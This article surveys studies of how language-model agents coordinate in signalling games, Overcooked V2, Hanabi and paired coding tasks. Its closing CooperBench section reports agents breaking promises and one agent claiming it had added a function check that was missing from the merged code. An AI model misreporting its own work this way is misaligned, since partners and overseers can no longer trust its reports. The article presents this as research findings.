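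A model can play a game as a *text agent* or a *code agent*. A text agent reads a description of the situation and chooses one action at a time. A code agent reads the rules once and writes a program, which then plays without consulting the model again. Hayler and colleagues tried both on nine small games. As text agents, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 each played with a copy of itself, and in seven of the nine games both had failure rates between 4% and 53%. They argue that the rate should be close to zero in games this simple.

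### Cat and Dog

In the Cat and Dog game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, has to guess which it is. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, and neither choice changes the score. She can also remove the wall, which loses the pair 5 points, or end the game, which gains them 1 point. If she doesn't end the game, Bob can either guess or end it himself. A correct guess gains the pair 10 points, a wrong one loses them 10, and ending the game gains them half a point.

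"Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" both work perfectly if the players share them. Suppose Alice signals, and Bob guesses using the same convention with probability $p$. The pair then expects

$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10.$$

Removing the wall always earns 10 − 5 = 5 points, so signalling is better only if $p$ is above 3/4. For strangers with no reason to prefer either meaning, $p = 1/2$ and signalling earns 0 points on average, so Alice should remove the wall.

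Google's Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, signalled anyway. It wrote that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other", then paired the light with the cat because an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated the opposite meaning as natural because a light suggests an active warning, so it guessed dog. Gemini used its convention consistently, so it coordinated well with a copy of itself and badly with other models.

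Most of the other models didn't even have a consistent private convention. Some turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so Bob learned nothing from it. GPT-5.2, playing Alice, removed the wall about 75% of the time. When the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy, it did so only about 5% of the time, and otherwise turned the light on for both animals. This information should have helped, since copies with a stable idea of what is natural could score 10 every time, but it made the model more confident in a convention it didn't have.

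### Alphabetical order

Code agents often chose between equivalent options by alphabetical order, and this sometimes helped them coordinate. In one game, a player can show which of two cards it holds, 1 or 2, by choosing A or C. Programs written by different models mostly paired A with 1 and C with 2, and averaged 9.5 points out of 10, compared with 8 for the safe choice. A method like Other-Play, which ignores labels, would have made the safe choice and scored 8.

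In Cat and Dog, alphabetical order did not lead the agents to compatible choices. They put cat before dog, but some put "on" before "off", even though "off" comes first alphabetically, while others treated off as 0 and on as 1. Programs from different models averaged −0.5 points, which is worse than if Alice had ended every game immediately.

Agents that apply the alphabetical rule correctly can still disagree if they read the task in different languages. Hayler and colleagues point out that dog comes before cat in German, because the words are *Hund* and *Katze*. In the salad example, lettuce comes before tomato in English, but *pomidor* (tomato) comes before *sałata* (lettuce) in Polish, so an English-reading cook and a Polish-reading cook could both follow the alphabet and plate different foods.

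Agents can also choose differently when a label favors one option and the payoffs favor another. In a game with several levers, one lever was worth 1.01 points, slightly more than the others, and a different lever was labeled "big red arrow". Programs written by Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while those written by Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever worth more. Two salad cooks could likewise start with different ingredients if the recipe named the lettuce first but the tomato was a little quicker to plate.

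### A shared statement of principles

Hayler and colleagues' remedy is a *coordination-friendly definition*, a short text that independent developers could all include in their agents' instructions. The version they wrote by hand tells an agent to avoid plans that rely on arbitrary conventions. A plan is suspect if a different signal would work equally well, or if two interchangeable players could swap roles.

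In Cat and Dog, this rules out both meanings of the light and leaves the option of removing the wall. The table shows how often text agents failed when paired with a copy of themselves, without and with the statement. The ten-round game is like a repeated Cat and Dog, so players can learn each other's signals.

| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 53% → 0% | 9% → 0% |
| Ten-round signalling | 4% → 0% | 16% → 0% |
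| Brittle Bridge | 14% → 30% | 10% → 10% |
| Narrow Tunnel | 0% → 0% | 2% → 2% |

The statement reduced failures in six of the nine games for Grok and in five for GPT-5.2. It also worked between different models. In a later test of Cat and Dog with four models, every pairing scored 5 in every game once the agents had the statement. Showing agents examples of good coordination in other games was much less reliable.

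The drawback is that agents become too cautious. In the ten-round game, Grok's average score fell from 96 to 50 and GPT-5.2's from 83 to 50, because the agents accepted a lower score to reveal the answer in every round instead of learning a signal.

The statement has a different drawback in Brittle Bridge. Two agents have to cross a bridge that collapses if both are on it for more than one turn in a row, so one has to let the other go first. Judging by its average score, Grok's failures without the statement were collapses. With the statement, the bridge held in all 50 games, but in 30% of them the agents took 20 turns or more because each was waiting for the other to step on.

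Both issues would probably arise with the salad. A cook following the statement would reject plating either food first and combine them instead, as with Other-Play. But the cook would also have to reject "I chop the tomato and you chop the lettuce", and both cooks might end up standing at the counter.

The statement helped code agents less. It raised the average score in Cat and Dog from −0.5 to 4.5 when different models played together, but in most of the other games it didn't close the gap between self-play and cross-play.

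### Programs that the models test and revise

Hayler and colleagues' code agents wrote their programs in one pass. Chirra and colleagues instead gave each model up to two hours to write a program, run it with a copy of itself, study the results and revise the code. The model couldn't see other runs or search the internet. The researchers told it that its eventual partners would be independent and might not share its conventions. Each model did this six times, with differently worded instructions.

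Language-model agents score far better than agents trained by reinforcement learning on Overcooked V2, the benchmark in which only one cook can see which soup to make. The table gives self-play scores first and cross-play scores second for two of the models. The last column gives the best cross-play score of any trained method in the comparison.

| Layout | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Best trained method |
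|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, simple | 200 / 196 | 198 / 191 | 112 |
| Demonstration, wide | 212 / 203 | 213 / 211 | 62 |
| Button, simple | 134 / 134 | 138 / 137 | 46 |
| Button, ring | 158 / 130 | 152 / 150 | 83 |
| Feedback, simple | 174 / 172 | 161 / 155 | 7 |
| Feedback, wide | 231 / 218 | 214 / 177 | 23 |

The feedback layouts are the most striking because the cooks have to develop a signalling system as they go. Claude Fable 5.1's programs do this in ways that resemble Bayesian Delegation. In one, the uninformed cook keeps 17 possible explanations of its partner's signals and updates their probabilities after deliveries. In another, the informed cook switches to a different signal if the pot stays empty for 20 steps or the partner adds the wrong ingredient.

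Several programs also handle cases where two agents each wait for the other. One by GPT-6 Astra holds back when the pot needs one more ingredient and the partner is already carrying one, but stops waiting if nothing changes for six steps. Another gives way to a partner with more urgent cargo, ranking a finished dish above a raw ingredient and a raw ingredient above an empty plate. If the cargo is equally urgent, the cook in one particular seat yields. This seat rule is arbitrary, and a partner's program could easily have the opposite one, but the agents don't get stuck for long because this program also steps aside for a partly random time when a blockage lasts.

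Programs written by different models were also compatible. Chirra and colleagues report that these pairings beat the best trained method's cross-play score in every Overcooked V2 layout they tested, and that the pairing of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did best. Some pairings still scored noticeably lower than the same programs did in self-play.

The researchers designed two new layouts, Block Grid and Pipeline Cook, which no model could have seen. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 76 in self-play and 64 in cross-play on Block Grid, and 80 and 75 on Pipeline Cook. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 90 and 80 on the two layouts with their own partners, but only 31 and 36 with others. The language models were therefore better at working with other partners, though not at the cooking itself.

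### Written conventions in Hanabi

People who play Hanabi often agree on what hints mean before they start, even if they have never practised together. Chirra and colleagues gave the models a written description of the H-group's beginner-level conventions, which many human players use. They then paired the resulting programs with the Will-Hanabi bot, a community-built program that follows those conventions.

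| Agent | Score with its own kind | Score with the bot |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 23.8 | 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no written conventions | 19.5 | 14.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, written conventions | 20.8 | 20.3 |
| Neural network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.1 | 22.0 |

Two copies of the bot score about 21 together, so Claude Fable 5.1 with written conventions was almost as good a partner for the bot as another copy. Off-belief learning agents played better with each other but couldn't interpret the bot's hints. The last row shows a method that combines the two approaches by training a neural network through self-play and also rewarding it for choosing the move that the language model's program would choose.

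Written conventions help mainly with partners who follow them. When paired with bots trained on records of human games, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 19.3 without the written conventions and 18.2 with them.

A designer who wants agents to use the same order could, in principle, tell them to "plate the tomato first" instead of programming a separate rule for each kitchen. But a model that knows a convention may still misapply it. When Chirra and colleagues quizzed four models on the Hanabi conventions, the models earned 83% to 89% of the points for recalling them but got only 42% to 75% of the worked examples right.

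### Why the results differ

Much of the difference comes from using stronger models. Chirra and colleagues also had three models write programs in one pass, as Hayler and colleagues had done. The average cross-play scores on the simple demonstration layout were 56 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 88 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 151 for GPT-6 Astra. Even without revision, GPT-6 Astra beat the strongest trained method in nine of the ten environments they compared.

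Revision also raised those three scores, to 85, 174 and 191, and improved on the one-pass programs in 25 of 30 comparisons. This is a little surprising, since the models revised their programs using only self-play, which usually encourages private conventions. The instruction to prepare for independent partners probably matters, because when Chirra and colleagues asked for the highest self-play score instead, the stronger models produced programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. But Hayler and colleagues had also told their agents to prepare for independent partners, so the instruction doesn't explain why the two studies disagree.

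The tasks also differ. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 155 in cross-play on the simple feedback layout of Overcooked V2, but as a text agent in Cat and Dog it removed the wall at most 11% of the time, far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Cat and Dog allows one signal and one guess, so players can't recover from a wrong assumption, whereas cooks in Overcooked V2 can watch what happens and try again. The comparison isn't clean, because the model chose its actions directly in one case and wrote programs in the other. Reasoning settings also matter, as Claude Opus 5 went from never removing the wall to removing it 74% of the time with more reasoning.

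A chance to learn during the game isn't enough by itself. Hayler and colleagues' game gave programs ten rounds in which to learn, but programs written by different models averaged only 25 points, half of what they would have scored by revealing the answer every time. Many of those programs assumed a convention from the start instead of checking what the partner understood. I suspect the difference depends more on whether a model can write a program that detects a misunderstanding and recovers from it than on how well the model judges which convention is natural.

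The remaining explanation is that the models share training data. Chirra and colleagues tested whether the models had memorised the benchmark by asking them about it. Both Claude models in the test could name all six layouts, but GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any and scored zero on describing the layouts' coordination problems. No model could draw a layout exactly. These answers, together with the results on the new layouts, make memorised solutions an unlikely explanation.

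However, it doesn't rule out shared habits. A model with no knowledge of a benchmark may still have learned the same ideas about cooking, politeness and program design as its partner. Without any written conventions, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 14.9 with the Hanabi bot, nearly three times the score of off-belief learning, and a likely reason is its familiarity with how people play. People rely on shared background too, so this needn't count against the agents. But the agents' success with each other may overstate how well they would do with a partner from a different background.

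### The order of sub-tasks

Neither study isolates the order of sub-tasks. Overcooked V2 cooks can add a soup's ingredients in any order, and most of the nine small games are about the meaning of a signal.

Narrow Tunnel comes closer, because it depends on who goes first. Two agents at opposite ends of a tunnel must swap places, but only one fits through the middle at a time. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a program in which the agent heading right waits, while GPT-5.2 wrote one in which the agent heading left waits. If Claude's program controls the agent heading right and GPT-5.2's controls the one heading left, both wait. If the programs are swapped, both agents try to enter and neither gets through, unless one program has a fallback. Across all pairings of different models, 17% of games failed.

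The salad task could test this more directly. Researchers could ask separate models to commit to one of the three routes without seeing each other, and compare their match rate with the one in three expected by chance. Repeating the test in several languages, and with the foods listed in a different order, would show whether the models match because of the task's structure or its wording. In a second round, researchers could let the agents watch each other and measure how much of any mismatch they can repair.

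### Agents that can talk but not watch

Chirra and colleagues' cooks could see at least part of each other's work but couldn't talk. In Khatua and colleagues' CooperBench experiments, pairs of coding agents could send messages at any time, but each agent worked on a separate copy of the software, and the researchers merged the results at the end. The leading pairs succeeded about half as often as one agent doing both jobs.

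Being able to talk made no significant difference to how often the agents succeeded. It did reduce clashing edits, because agents told each other which lines they were changing. But in one case, two agents agreed on exactly where each would work and never discussed the values their code should use.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42%, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, or made a promise its partner couldn't check. Only 26% were failures to communicate, such as leaving a direct question unanswered. The models they tested are older than those in Chirra and colleagues' study, so current agents may do better.

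Early and specific messages were associated with better results. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29% of runs had clashing edits, compared with 52% otherwise. This doesn't prove that the plan caused the difference, although the pattern held for both easy and hard tasks.

Some of the failures involved order. Khatua and colleagues list cases in which two agents agreed on what should come first but had no plan that would preserve that order after the merge. In another run, an agent promised to add a check at the start of a function and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged code. A cook could similarly fail to plate the tomato first as promised, but in an open kitchen the partner could see the empty plate.
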